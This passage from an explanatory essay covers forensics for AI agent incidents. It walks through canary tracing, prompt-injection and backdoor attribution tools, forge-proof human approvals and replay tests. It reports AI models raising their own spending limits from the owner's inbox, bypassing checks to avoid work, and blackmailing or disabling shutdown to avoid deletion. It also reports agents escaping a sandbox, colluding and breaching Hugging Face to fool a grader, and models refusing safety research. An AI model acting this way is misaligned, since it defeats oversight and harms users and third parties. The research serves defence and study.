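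A second AI reader doesn't solve the problem. In 11 cases, both readers gave the same answer, which was correct but unsupported, so their agreement added no evidence. Supplying the key helped both, but each still gave 15 unsupported answers across all 64 cases. A simple program that matched text and looked up the labels made no errors.

Yun and colleagues themselves removed the keys, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them. It covers only 13 banking tasks and involved no human investigators. A citation is the agent's own account of what it relied on, so it doesn't prove that the cited record caused the action. Exporting the key with the log, and letting ordinary software check whatever it can, is a modest step that takes little effort.

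### Tracing an agent to an account

The retailer at least knows that the agent was its own, but an outside victim often can't tell whose it was. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to an account, but can't easily find the right session among all the others. In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, contained an autonomous intrusion but couldn't tell from the traffic that it came from OpenAI. OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its evaluations. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, the attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected.

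That paper proposes to close the gap with canaries, which are distinctive markers placed in material the agent will read. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would run the search:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads and secretly chooses a set of markers. It puts them in a reply to the agent, or plants them on a page or server that the agent will probably visit.
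2. It notes when the agent read them, then sends the markers and a narrow time window to the companies that host models.
3. Each company searches the sessions active in that window and picks out those that contain enough of the markers.
4. The company investigates the matching accounts itself or, with the proper legal process, gives the results to the authority.

The simplest marker is an unusual string, such as a made-up reference code. When nobody tried to evade the search, the researchers recovered every code they had placed in a conversation or a server's response. Codes on web pages were harder to recover, because agents often strip or summarize a page before the model sees it. Even when another language model condensed the page, the best-placed codes survived more than 60% of the time.

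An operator who expects canaries can have software reword everything the agent receives, so the researchers also tested markers based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood combined with certain topics and habits of speech. They planted five markers at a time and counted a match when the detector found at least three or four of them, depending on the setting.

| Setting | Found without evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at known markers | False matches |
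|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 conversations were active in the time window, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, which used nine markers and required at least six to be found, cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but detected only 79.0% of the marked conversations. The output is therefore a list of candidates to investigate, and suspending every account on it would be reckless.

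Aimed rewriting defeated most searches of conversations. In a test with nine markers, though, it doubled the length of messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which a scammer's agent might need. An attacker could instead discard every input that seemed to contain enough markers, but at the stricter setting this discarded 84.0% of ordinary conversations.

The test data limit how far these rates apply. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking exercises came from only 150 sessions. Marked pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method also requires that the agent still be active after the victim complains and that a hosting company keep logs and cooperate, so it can't trace an agent that attacked once and stopped, or one whose operator runs the model on private hardware.

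### Linking attacks and identifying the software

An attacker may try the same trick on many agents, each of which encounters only one attempt. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions that pass through a gateway shared by an organization's agents. Its software scores each pair of sessions on how similar their tool-call sequences and their prompts' writing styles are.

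The researchers measured success as the chance that two sessions from one campaign score higher than two from different campaigns, so guessing would give 0.5. The result on a synthetic test set was 0.82, but much of that came from writing style. It fell to 0.599 when they compared one attacker writing in different styles with different attackers sharing a style. Writing style alone gave 0.271, meaning that it usually ranked the wrong pair higher, while tool use alone gave 0.686.

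In controlled tests on real agent frameworks, the scores ranged from 0.663 to 0.713. Park and colleagues recommend using the method only to choose which sessions an analyst should examine together. That limit seems right, since two strangers who copy the same attack template could easily look like one person.

Other researchers try to identify the software behind an attack. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services whose requirements attacking agents must meet to obtain fake credentials. One requires the agent to name the model it runs on and then write several texts, such as a risk assessment. The agent often gives the model's real name. If it doesn't, a classifier compares its writing with samples from known models.

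Combining the two methods identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. Using the prose alone was right 45% to 54% of the time when the classifier had seen similar runs. Another decoy used technical behavior to identify the harness, and picked the right one out of four in 92% of runs. For example, it delays a reply for 150 seconds and records when the harness times out.

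The researchers also told six models to give a false name, and the models did so in 92% of runs. The combined method's accuracy fell to 8% because it accepted any plausible name. The prose classifier was still 77% accurate, and using it whenever the stated name wasn't among the known models raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%. An attacker might also disguise the prose, which this experiment didn't test.

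Pasquini and colleagues say they aim to identify what carried out an attack rather than who was behind it. A great many people use the same model in the same harness, so identifying them does not single out a user. It may help an authority decide which hosting company to ask, but only that company's records can link a session to an account.

Identifying an account doesn't establish who is responsible either. Somebody may have stolen it, opened it under a false name or shared it with a whole department. The problem is worst when an outsider hijacks an agent, because searching the hosting company's logs leads to the victim. If the retailer's agent began emailing strangers because of a hidden paragraph, even a perfect canary search would identify only the retailer's account or its supplier's, and would reveal nothing about who wrote the paragraph.

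### Proving that a person approved an action

Suppose the log shows that the retailer's support employee approved the email with the forty records. The agent may have supplied that approval itself. Or the employee may have let the agent handle approvals to save time, and may now be blaming it for acting alone. With only an ordinary confirmation, investigators can't tell either case from a genuine approval.

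Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) showed in *I-HITL* how easily an agent can approve its own actions. They gave agents a digital wallet from the payments company Circle, with a daily limit of 0.01 USDC (a digital coin pegged to the dollar). Raising the limit required a passcode that Circle emailed to the owner. The agents could read the owner's inbox, as personal agents often can.

The researchers asked ten models to pay three invoices of 0.01 USDC each, and ran each model 20 times. No attacker was involved and nobody mentioned the limit. Nine models fetched the passcode and raised their own limit in at least one run. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the unpaid invoices to the user. In a separate test, the task was only to summarize the inbox, which held emails from an attacker posing as the user. Five models raised the limit and paid the attacker. Circle has since warned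 customers not to give an agent access to the inbox that receives the passcodes.

Taking away the inbox fixes this case, but Breckenridge and colleagues prove a more general result. If all communication between a person and a service goes through a computer the agent controls, the agent can read whatever the service shows the person and send whatever the person could send. It can therefore imitate an approval exactly, and no protocol can prevent this without a trusted device or channel outside the agent's control.

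A separate device works only if the person and the device have a connection that the agent can't fully imitate, such as a physical button next to a screen that shows the true request. The service also has to verify that approvals come from that device. Otherwise the agent could register its own signing key and approve everything with it. Some devices solve this with attestation, in which the manufacturer's signature proves that the device created the key.

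A dishonest user who can copy the key off the device can give it to the agent and later deny any approval. The key must therefore be impossible to extract, and the device must be able to prove that too.

Most familiar methods fail these tests. The agent may be able to read codes sent by text message or email. A standard security key has a trustworthy button but no screen, so a press shows that the person agreed to something but not what they agreed to. A Ledger hardware wallet can meet all the requirements with a suitable app. But if its key comes from the user's recovery phrase, the protection works only if the user is honest, because anyone who knows the phrase can recreate the key.

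Breckenridge and colleagues also built a phone app, Countersign, that meets the requirements under certain assumptions. During setup, the phone creates a key in its secure hardware and provides the service with evidence, backed by Apple or Google, that the key and app are genuine. When an agent requests a protected action, the app displays it and requires a fingerprint or face scan. The phone then signs that exact request, and the service acts only if the signature is valid.

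The app relies on the phone's operating system to display the request accurately. On an iPhone, the service can't check whether someone has tampered with the operating system. An Android phone provides some evidence of tampering, but may not reveal an attack that happens after the phone starts up. Users could also hand the phone to a colleague, and the prototype has no solution for a lost key.

In the retailer's case, a signed approval could show that the employee's phone was used to approve sending that exact file to that address. The approval would be genuine even if the agent had requested the export because of a hidden paragraph. It would not show that the employee had opened the attachment or noticed that it contained forty customers' records.

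## Finding the content that caused an action

Suppose the retailer kept the complete context its agent had when it emailed the forty records. That context could be tens of thousands of words long. An investigator who suspects a hijack has to find the text that might have caused the email, then test whether it did. These steps need different methods because the context can contain hostile text that didn't affect what the agent did.

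### Ranking passages by attention

When a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much that token contributes to the result. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to trace a harmful output back to the passages behind it. It takes the user's instruction, the context cut into passages of about 100 words, and an output somebody has already identified as harmful. It then ranks the passages, and the investigator examines the top few (five by default).

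The simplest way to score a passage is to average the attention between its tokens and the output. This works poorly because most of those weights are noise, and the meaningful attention falls on a few tokens, often punctuation marks. The weights also add up to one, so if an attacker plants the same instruction five times, the copies split the attention a single copy would get.

AttnTrace reduces the noise by averaging only the five highest token weights in each passage. To separate the copies, it draws a random 40% of the passages, scores those alone, and averages the scores over 30 draws. A draw contains two of the five copies on average, so each copy stands out more.

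In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, researchers planted an instruction five times in contexts that averaged 10,000 to 18,000 words. Between 96% and 99% of the passages that AttnTrace picked were malicious. They included only 78% to 85% of all the malicious passages, partly because an instruction could straddle two passages, which left more than five to find. Each trace took 19 to 44 seconds on a data-center processor, compared with six to eleven minutes for the best earlier method. AttnTrace also works on false statements that contain no instruction. When five of 50 retrieved passages were false, it found 89% to 96% of the false ones.

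Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that works with medical records and retrieves 50 texts from memory for each query. They planted three malicious texts in its memory, designed to take effect when a query contained a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded 76% to 93% of the time, depending on how the researchers had composed the trigger. The five texts AttnTrace selected included 94% to 100% of the malicious texts. At least two of the five were always not malicious, because the researchers had planted only three. After they removed all five, the attack succeeded only 2% to 7% of the time.

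AttnTrace returns five passages even if the agent simply made a mistake and nobody planted anything, which is a problem in a real investigation. One remedy is to run a separate detector on those passages. DataSentinel, a detector for planted instructions, flagged every long context, including the clean ones. When given only AttnTrace's top three passages, it flagged 6% of the clean contexts and missed between 0% and 21% of the attacks, depending on their type.

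An attacker who knows about AttnTrace could try to write text that steers the model without drawing its attention. The AttnTrace paper tested this with a program that had full access to the model and could revise the wording up to 10,000 times. AttnTrace still ranked the malicious text first in every case where the attack worked, but the test used only 50 questions and short contexts. Splitting an instruction into four scattered fragments was somewhat better at evading AttnTrace, whose top five picks then included 77% to 87% of the fragments. The top ten included 88% to 98%, but also more innocent passages.

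Outsiders can't see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so Wang and colleagues gave the same context and output to Llama 3.1 8B and used its attention weights. This method found 92% of the malicious passages behind GPT-5's outputs in one test. But the weights reflect how Llama connects a passage to the output, and GPT-5 may have produced that output for another reason. Ranking passages by these weights can help an investigator decide where to look, but it is only weak evidence of cause.

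### Searching for planted instructions

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, search the material itself and don't need the agent's output or access to its model. The investigator supplies the original task and a document or tool result that somebody already suspects. PromptLocate then marks the words that it judges to be planted, in three steps:

1. It splits the material into short segments, at the ends of sentences and wherever two neighboring words differ enough in meaning.
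2. It looks for planted instructions with a detector, which is a small language model told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has diverted it. The software finds the shortest opening stretch of the material that has this effect, marks the last segment of that stretch, removes it, and repeats the search until the rest passes.
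3. It looks for data that the attacker supplied along with the instruction, which usually doesn't set off the detector. Another small model estimates how probable the later text is with and without the segments that follow a marked instruction. If those segments make the later text less probable, they probably don't belong, and the software marks them too.

Testing whole stretches helps because a single segment may contain too little of an instruction to trigger the detector. In one experiment, the detector missed 63% of the contaminated segments when it checked them one at a time, but the full method found at least 95% of the planted words. PromptLocate's results varied more on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks for agents. It found 73% to 96% of the planted words there, and 86% to 98% of the words it marked were planted. A search took about 11 seconds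 on a modest graphics processor.

Jia and colleagues also tried the method on product reviews. They took 30 products from Amazon's review data and gave each one seven genuine reviews and three malicious ones. The three malicious reviews each contained part of a single instruction for a summarizing model to report poor quality. One version of the attack used hand-written wording, and another used wording optimized by a program.

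| Method | Clean reviews flagged, hand-written attack | Malicious reviews missed, hand-written attack | Clean reviews flagged, optimized attack | Malicious reviews missed, optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard detector, one review at a time | 60% | 69% | 19% | 82% |
| Detector trained on segments, one review at a time | 44% | 32% | 68% | 64% |
| PromptLocate's full search | 1% | 2% | 0% | 4% |

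Every review belongs to an account, so a shop could use these results to identify the accounts that posted the malicious reviews. But the attacks often failed. The summary reported poor quality for 30.0% of the products under the hand-written attack and 56.7% under the optimized one. PromptLocate found nearly all the malicious reviews under both attacks, so finding one doesn't show that it changed the summary.

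The method held up fairly well against eight attacks designed to evade it, scoring from 0.86 to 0.96 on a scale where 1 means the marked text exactly matches the planted text. It did worst when the attacker mixed genuine text into the planted data or put the data before the instruction. All eight tests assumed that somebody had already noticed the contamination.

PromptLocate is unlikely to find false data that contains no instruction, such as a changed address in the retailer's customer database. It may also work poorly on long contexts. When Wang and colleagues ran it on contexts of about 11,000 words, it marked an average of 1,173 tokens, of which 1,093 were clean. They suspect this is because its detector was not trained on long documents. An investigator with a long context could use AttnTrace to narrow it down, then run PromptLocate on the remaining passages.

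### Tracing a backdoor to training files

If an attacker poisoned the model's training data, the context contains at most a trigger, and the investigator has to search the training data instead. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which does this for models that suggest code to programmers. CodeTracer starts from a report of an insecure suggestion and the code that came before it. It also needs all the files used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a more specialized purpose), so in practice the model's developer has to run it.

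A language model first writes a "fingerprint" of the insecure suggestion. The fingerprint includes the insecure snippet and describes the vulnerability and how it might be disguised. CodeTracer compares the snippet with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. The language model then reads each of these files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behavior.

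Most tests mixed 20 poisoned files with 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, and a trace took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The attacks initially succeeded between 17% and 89% of the time. Removing the files that CodeTracer flagged reduced the rate to 3% or less.

The method also flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files in these tests. The false-positive rate therefore rounds to 0.00, but more than half of the flagged files were clean. Losing a few dozen good files is acceptable to a developer cleaning a dataset, but accusing the author of a flagged file requires much better evidence.

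CodeTracer found most poisoned files even when the attacker knew how it worked. It missed 5% when the attacker padded the malicious functions with unrelated code, and 2% when the attacker added comments telling the language model not to analyze the code. But it finds files that resemble the bad suggestion, which doesn't prove that they caused it. It may flag a programmer who innocently wrote the same insecure pattern, even if that programmer's file had no effect on the model. Gao and colleagues assume that users report suggestions honestly, and they recommend that a person check for fabricated reports. They leave agents to future work.

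### Replaying the agent without the suspicious text

The most direct test of cause is a counterfactual replay, in which the investigator reruns the agent from a saved point with one element changed to see whether the harmful action recurs. To test for an outside cause, the investigator changes the suspicious text. Replays can also help to study an agent's motives.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, built a live defense on this principle. Whenever a tool result enters the context, AgentSentry pauses the agent and asks the model what it would do next, without carrying out the answer. It can change two things between replays:

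- **The user's request.** AgentSentry either keeps it or replaces it with a standard question. The question asks whether the material contains text that tries to direct the agent and, if so, asks the model to quote the text and give the action it leads to.
- **The tool result.** AgentSentry either keeps it or deletes the text that the model quoted.

This makes four combinations. Everything else stays the same, including the model's settings and the saved results of earlier tool calls. Two actions count as the same only if they call the same tools with the same arguments.

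In one example, a user asks the agent to arrange a lunch. The agent checks the day's calendar, where an event description contains a hidden instruction to read the user's unread email, forward the contents to the attacker, delete the sent message and then go back to arranging the lunch. AgentSentry makes its comparisons at three points: before the agent looks up a contact, before it creates the lunch event and before it reads the unread email. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

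| Comparison | Look up contact | Create event | Read unread email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the planned action disappear if the standard question replaces the user's request? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Under the standard question, does the action that the hidden text leads to disappear if the text is deleted? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the hidden text deleted, does the planned action still depend on the user's request? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
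| With the user's request kept, does the planned action disappear if the hidden text is deleted? | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is the main test of whether the hidden instruction caused an action. The instruction was already in the context when the agent planned to look up the contact and create the event, but the agent still made both plans when the instruction was deleted. The third row shows that both plans depended on the user's request. The second row shows that the instruction could already have produced a harmful action at those two points, but it hadn't changed what the agent was about to do.

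By contrast, the plan to read the unread email disappeared when AgentSentry deleted the hidden text and kept the user's request, so the hidden text caused that plan. This also explains the 0 in the third row, because without the hidden text the agent didn't plan to read the email under either version of the request.

The top row would have misled an investigator who relied on it alone. Its value is 1 even for the unread email, which could suggest that the user's request caused that action. But the standard question gives the model a completely different task, so a plan can disappear for reasons unrelated to what the user wanted.

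AgentSentry blocked the email step and deleted the instruction, and the agent then arranged the lunch. In the wider AgentDojo tests, none of 949 attacks succeeded against any of the three models, which puts the true success rate below about 0.4%. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded 26% to 39% of the time on average. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are old.

AgentSentry also intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. AttriGuard, a rival defense that replays the agent with a toned-down version of the outside material, intervened in 21% to 26%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because harmless actions often depend on outside material too. A replay that changes too much of that material will therefore make harmless text look like a cause.

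Deleting too little causes the opposite error. In a test against attackers who adapted to the defense, two of 19 working attacks still succeeded. When the researchers deleted only half of each suspicious passage, six did. In an investigation, a leftover fragment could keep causing the harmful action, and investigators could wrongly rule out the deleted part as a cause.

Both attacks that still worked against the normal version supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. They contained no instruction to delete, so AgentSentry had nothing to change between replays. An investigator could still test such an attack by replacing the false fact with the true one. In the retailer's case, that would mean restoring the bookkeeper's real address and checking where the agent sends the file.

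Replaying only the final step can also miss a cause. The researchers ran 96 longer attacks, and 11 succeeded. In half of the 96, hidden text led the agent to read more than the task required, and the agent then sent the extra material in an email the user had authorized. The tool and recipient were correct, so comparing the final action alone revealed little. AgentSentry stopped most of these attacks by tracking how its scores changed over three consecutive tool results. Without that feature, 43 of these 48 attacks succeeded, up from seven. An investigator should therefore replay the steps where the agent gathered the material as well as the step where it sent the email.

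### The probability of necessity

AgentSentry needs only one replay for each combination because its tests turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words. Agents in ordinary use often leave it on, so the same context can lead to a leak in one run and a harmless reply in the next. An investigator then has to run many replays with the suspicious text and many with a neutralized version, and compare how often each leads to a leak.

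Let p1 be the rate of the harmful action with the text, and p0 the rate with the text neutralized. The probability of necessity is the chance that the harm would not have happened without the text, given that the text was there and the harm did happen. The estimate is:

(p1 − p0) / p1

In an invented example, the retailer's agent leaks the records in 46 of 50 replays with the hidden paragraph and in 1 of 50 without it. The estimated share of leaks that would not have happened without the paragraph is (0.92 − 0.02) / 0.92, or about 0.98, which is about 45 of the 46 leaks.

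Suppose the agent leaks in 30 of 50 replays without the paragraph. The estimate falls to 0.32 / 0.92, or about 0.35. The paragraph made a leak more likely, but about two-thirds of the leaks would have happened anyway, and the investigator still has to find out why. The effect is even weaker for the paired emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, where the false claim of authority raised the rate of improper replies only slightly and the average estimate is about 0.08.

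The formula depends on several assumptions. The replays must match the original run in everything that affects the agent, including the model version, its settings and the rest of the context. Neutralizing the text must remove its influence and change nothing else. The original run must also have been typical, since nobody can recover the random choices the model made during it.

The formula also assumes that the text never prevents a leak that would otherwise have happened. A clumsy hidden paragraph might prevent one by making the agent suspicious, in which case the formula gives a minimum. In the mixed example, the agent behaved safely in 20 of the 50 replays without the paragraph, so at most 20 of the 46 leaks with it can have depended on it. The true value would then lie between 16/46 (about 0.35) and 20/46 (about 0.43).

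### When replays mislead

These figures are estimates from a limited number of runs. With 50 replays each way, a 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 0.98 runs from roughly 0.85 to nearly 1, and the one for 0.35 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. A handful of replays can be misleading, since an agent that leaks in 40% of its runs will still produce five clean runs in a row about 8% of the time. An investigator who tests twenty passages and reports the highest score will probably overstate that passage's true score, and should confirm the result with fresh replays.

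Replays can also fail to identify the texts that caused an action when there were two of them. Suppose the customer's email and a help page each contained an instruction to export the records, and either one was enough. If the investigator deletes only one instruction, the agent still leaks the records because of the other, so both texts get a score near zero.

The same problem appeared when Wang and colleagues planted five copies of an instruction and tried a method that removes one passage at a time. Only 17% to 21% of the passages it picked were malicious, compared with 94% to 98% for a method that tested each passage on its own. An investigator can therefore delete all the suspicious passages and then restore each one alone. That fails if the attacker has split an instruction into fragments that work only together, so the investigator may have to test combinations as well. Ten suspicious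 passages have 1,024 possible combinations, so it helps to narrow the list first.

Live services also complicate a replay. If the owner of the original web page has removed the hidden text, a harmless result proves nothing. A replay with working tools could also send the forty records a second time. AgentSentry avoids both problems by reusing saved tool results and never carrying out an action. This works well for a single step, but in a longer replay the agent may request something it didn't request originally, so there will be no saved result to use. The investigator then has to simulate the service or end the comparison there.

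The model may also have changed. If the developer has updated or retired it, the investigator can only replay the incident on a different version, which may respond differently to the same text. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 followed planted text about twice as often as the later GPT-5.4, so a replay on the newer model could make a paragraph look harmless even though it hijacked the older one. A deployer that runs an open model can keep a copy of the old version, but only the developer can preserve a hosted model and give investigators access to it.

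### What a proven cause leaves open

A high probability of necessity doesn't by itself show that anyone hijacked the agent. If a customer emails to ask for her own invoice and the agent sends it, her email caused the action, and the replays would give a probability near 1. To call an incident a compromise, an investigator also has to show that the text came from a third party and made the agent act against the people it should serve.

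Replays don't identify who planted the text. If it came from the agent's memory, the investigator can find the older session that saved it and replay that session, which may lead back to a web page or an email. Finding out who planted it then depends on ordinary evidence such as account records and edit histories. A hidden instruction in a company document, for example, may have come from an outsider, an employee or a security tester who forgot to remove it.

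Whether a sound agent should have resisted the text is a separate question. An investigator can get some evidence by giving the same context to other models. When Zscaler did something similar with a fake license page, four of 26 models paid. If nearly every comparable model ignores the retailer's hidden paragraph, the model or harness that followed it looks unusually weak. If most of them follow it, the decision to let any such agent read strangers' email while it had access to the whole customer database looks worse. Neither result settles how much resistance the retailer was entitled to expect.

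The probability of necessity also doesn't measure a share of the blame. If an investigator left the hidden paragraph in place but restricted the agent to one customer's records, the leak of forty records would also disappear, so the broad database access would score close to 1 too. Shares of the blame would add up to 1, but these scores add up to nearly 2 because the paragraph and the access were both necessary.

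## Testing whether the agent acted on its own

Suppose an investigator neutralizes every suspicious passage in the retailer's case, and the agent still emails the forty records in most replays. An attacker may still have caused the leak without leaving a suspicious passage, for instance by changing an address in the customer database or poisoning the model's training data. Even if no outsider was involved, the agent may have misread the request or failed to notice that its search had returned forty accounts. To call the leak misalignment, the investigator needs evidence that the agent knew the retailer would object and sent the file anyway.

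### From reasoning to prediction

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics. The essay draws on a 2026 conference paper, *Model Incrimination*, which studied six settings where models behave in worrying ways. Researchers first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and list the explanations for its behavior that this reasoning suggests. They then work out what the model would do in a changed situation if each explanation were true, and run the model in that situation many times.

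A model's chain of thought can be misleading, so it only supplies hypotheses about the model's motive. Nobody can check these hypotheses against the true motive directly, so the paper looks for separate experiments that agree. In the essay, a motive is any simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations, so the term doesn't imply a humanlike mind.

In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson ran such a test on an action that many people would approve of. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve a firm's email to investors. A legal file showed that the firm's main client used the firm's product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed concerns in the email. It never did when the researchers replaced the file's contents with something mundane, so the surveillance material triggered the behavior.

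The model's reasoning mentioned ethics, legal duties and harm to investors, among other concerns. Removing the ethical content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several of these factors together. With the same content, the model disclosed its concerns to the firm's board 88% of the time, to a regulator 23% and to landlords 11%. These rates would probably have been more even if the model had acted on ethical concern alone.

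Changing one factor at a time can miss a cause, because a strong cause can hide a weaker one. Moving the firm's client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several other motives. The model's own justifications were little help, because they included many motives at once without showing which mattered most.

Tests like these can also fail if the model recognizes them as tests. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a simulation, but it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. Aditya and Gerson infer that it noticed the artificial setting but didn't adjust its behavior to do well. This check can only detect suspicions that the model writes down.

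### The shortcuts of Kimi K2 Thinking

The essay's main example is a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers asked it to set up an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data), add a marker file, and commit the file, meaning save it to the project's history. The project already contained a great many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

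The model's reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. Sometimes it also argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. These remarks suggested that the model was avoiding effort, but it might also have mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone.

The two explanations predict different behavior. If the model was avoiding effort, it should have taken the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. If the model had misunderstood, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers concluded that the workaround was intentional.

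They then tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove. If it did, they reasoned, it would try to hide the workaround. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would examine, and only a broad review would catch the workaround. The model did not choose the narrow review more often after a workaround than after honest work.

The essay finds "real laziness, but no substantial evidence of misalignment", and warns that this "could easily be wrong". The model may have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice of review. It may also have known that it was breaking a rule and been unwilling to hide it. This last possibility is the most serious, because misalignment requires only that the model knew it was breaking the rule. The lack of a cover-up is therefore only weak evidence in the model's favor, although a cover-up would have been strong evidence against it.

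Such tests also need many runs when the behavior is rare. If the agent uses a workaround in 13% of runs, a hundred runs will produce only about 13 workarounds to check for a cover-up. An investigator would need more than 300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the rate.

Even then, the experiments show what the model tends to do, which is weaker than showing why it did something on one occasion. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), earlier work on autonomous agents found that the randomness of their decisions fundamentally limits how well an incident can be reconstructed. Good experiments can make effort avoidance the most likely explanation for a particular workaround, but they can't rule out that the model was confused that time.

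### Alarming behavior with a benign cause

Claude Opus 4.5 once made up web search results when the real ones contained fake defamatory material about Anthropic, its developer. This looked like deception, perhaps to protect the company. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore, and had invented other results instead.

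Defensive training can therefore cause harm. If the retailer's agent behaved this way, it might mistake an angry but genuine customer complaint for an attack and give the support employee a false summary. The trace would show an agent deceiving its own user with no attacker involved, which an investigator could easily call misalignment. More training against injection might make the problem worse.

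A similar misreading may explain why some Claude models refused to help with safety research. *Investigating models for misalignment*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, evaluated three Claude models and found that those in the Claude 4.5 family refused certain kinds of safety work, such as research on reducing self-preservation in AI systems. Anthropic looked into similar refusals by the later Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model may have mistaken the requests for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

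In another case from the essay, models solving math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow themselves to be shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated and found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behavior disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first.

The essay's ten cases show that alarming behavior can have a benign explanation, but not how often it does. Some of the explanations are also only partial. For example, in 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it, and it still did so in 18% after researchers removed one instruction from the prompt.

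The word "benign" is also sometimes too favorable. In one of the ten cases, Claude Mythos Preview used overly aggressive methods because of an excessive drive to finish its user's task. Anthropic called a very similar tendency "misalignment" when it investigated its cybersecurity incidents. Readers may disagree about the label, so an investigator should report what the agent knew and what drove it.

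### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder that behaved like an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The company locked it out on July 13 and disclosed the incident on July 16, without knowing whose agent it was.

OpenAI has described how it connected its own models to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and its investigators had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the connection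 on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI ran them without its production safeguards, to measure their full abilities, and tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software, and they found they could use it to leave messages for one another. Some also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

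There they found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, the agents used the credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had already seen warning signs. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert found ExploitGym agents using the same service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 5 they discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and they took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 with a fresh installation, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication.

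Either a mistake or misalignment explains these events, rather than compromise or misuse. The accounts of the incident describe no outsider who steered the agents, and OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to attack test programs, not Hugging Face.

### What the agents were trying to do

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behavior. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

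The agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to find information about a grading check that didn't exist. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from the program it was attacking. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, but within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of them. They assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by a shortcut, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's grader didn't check for shortcuts, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the calculated flags.

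Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
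| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

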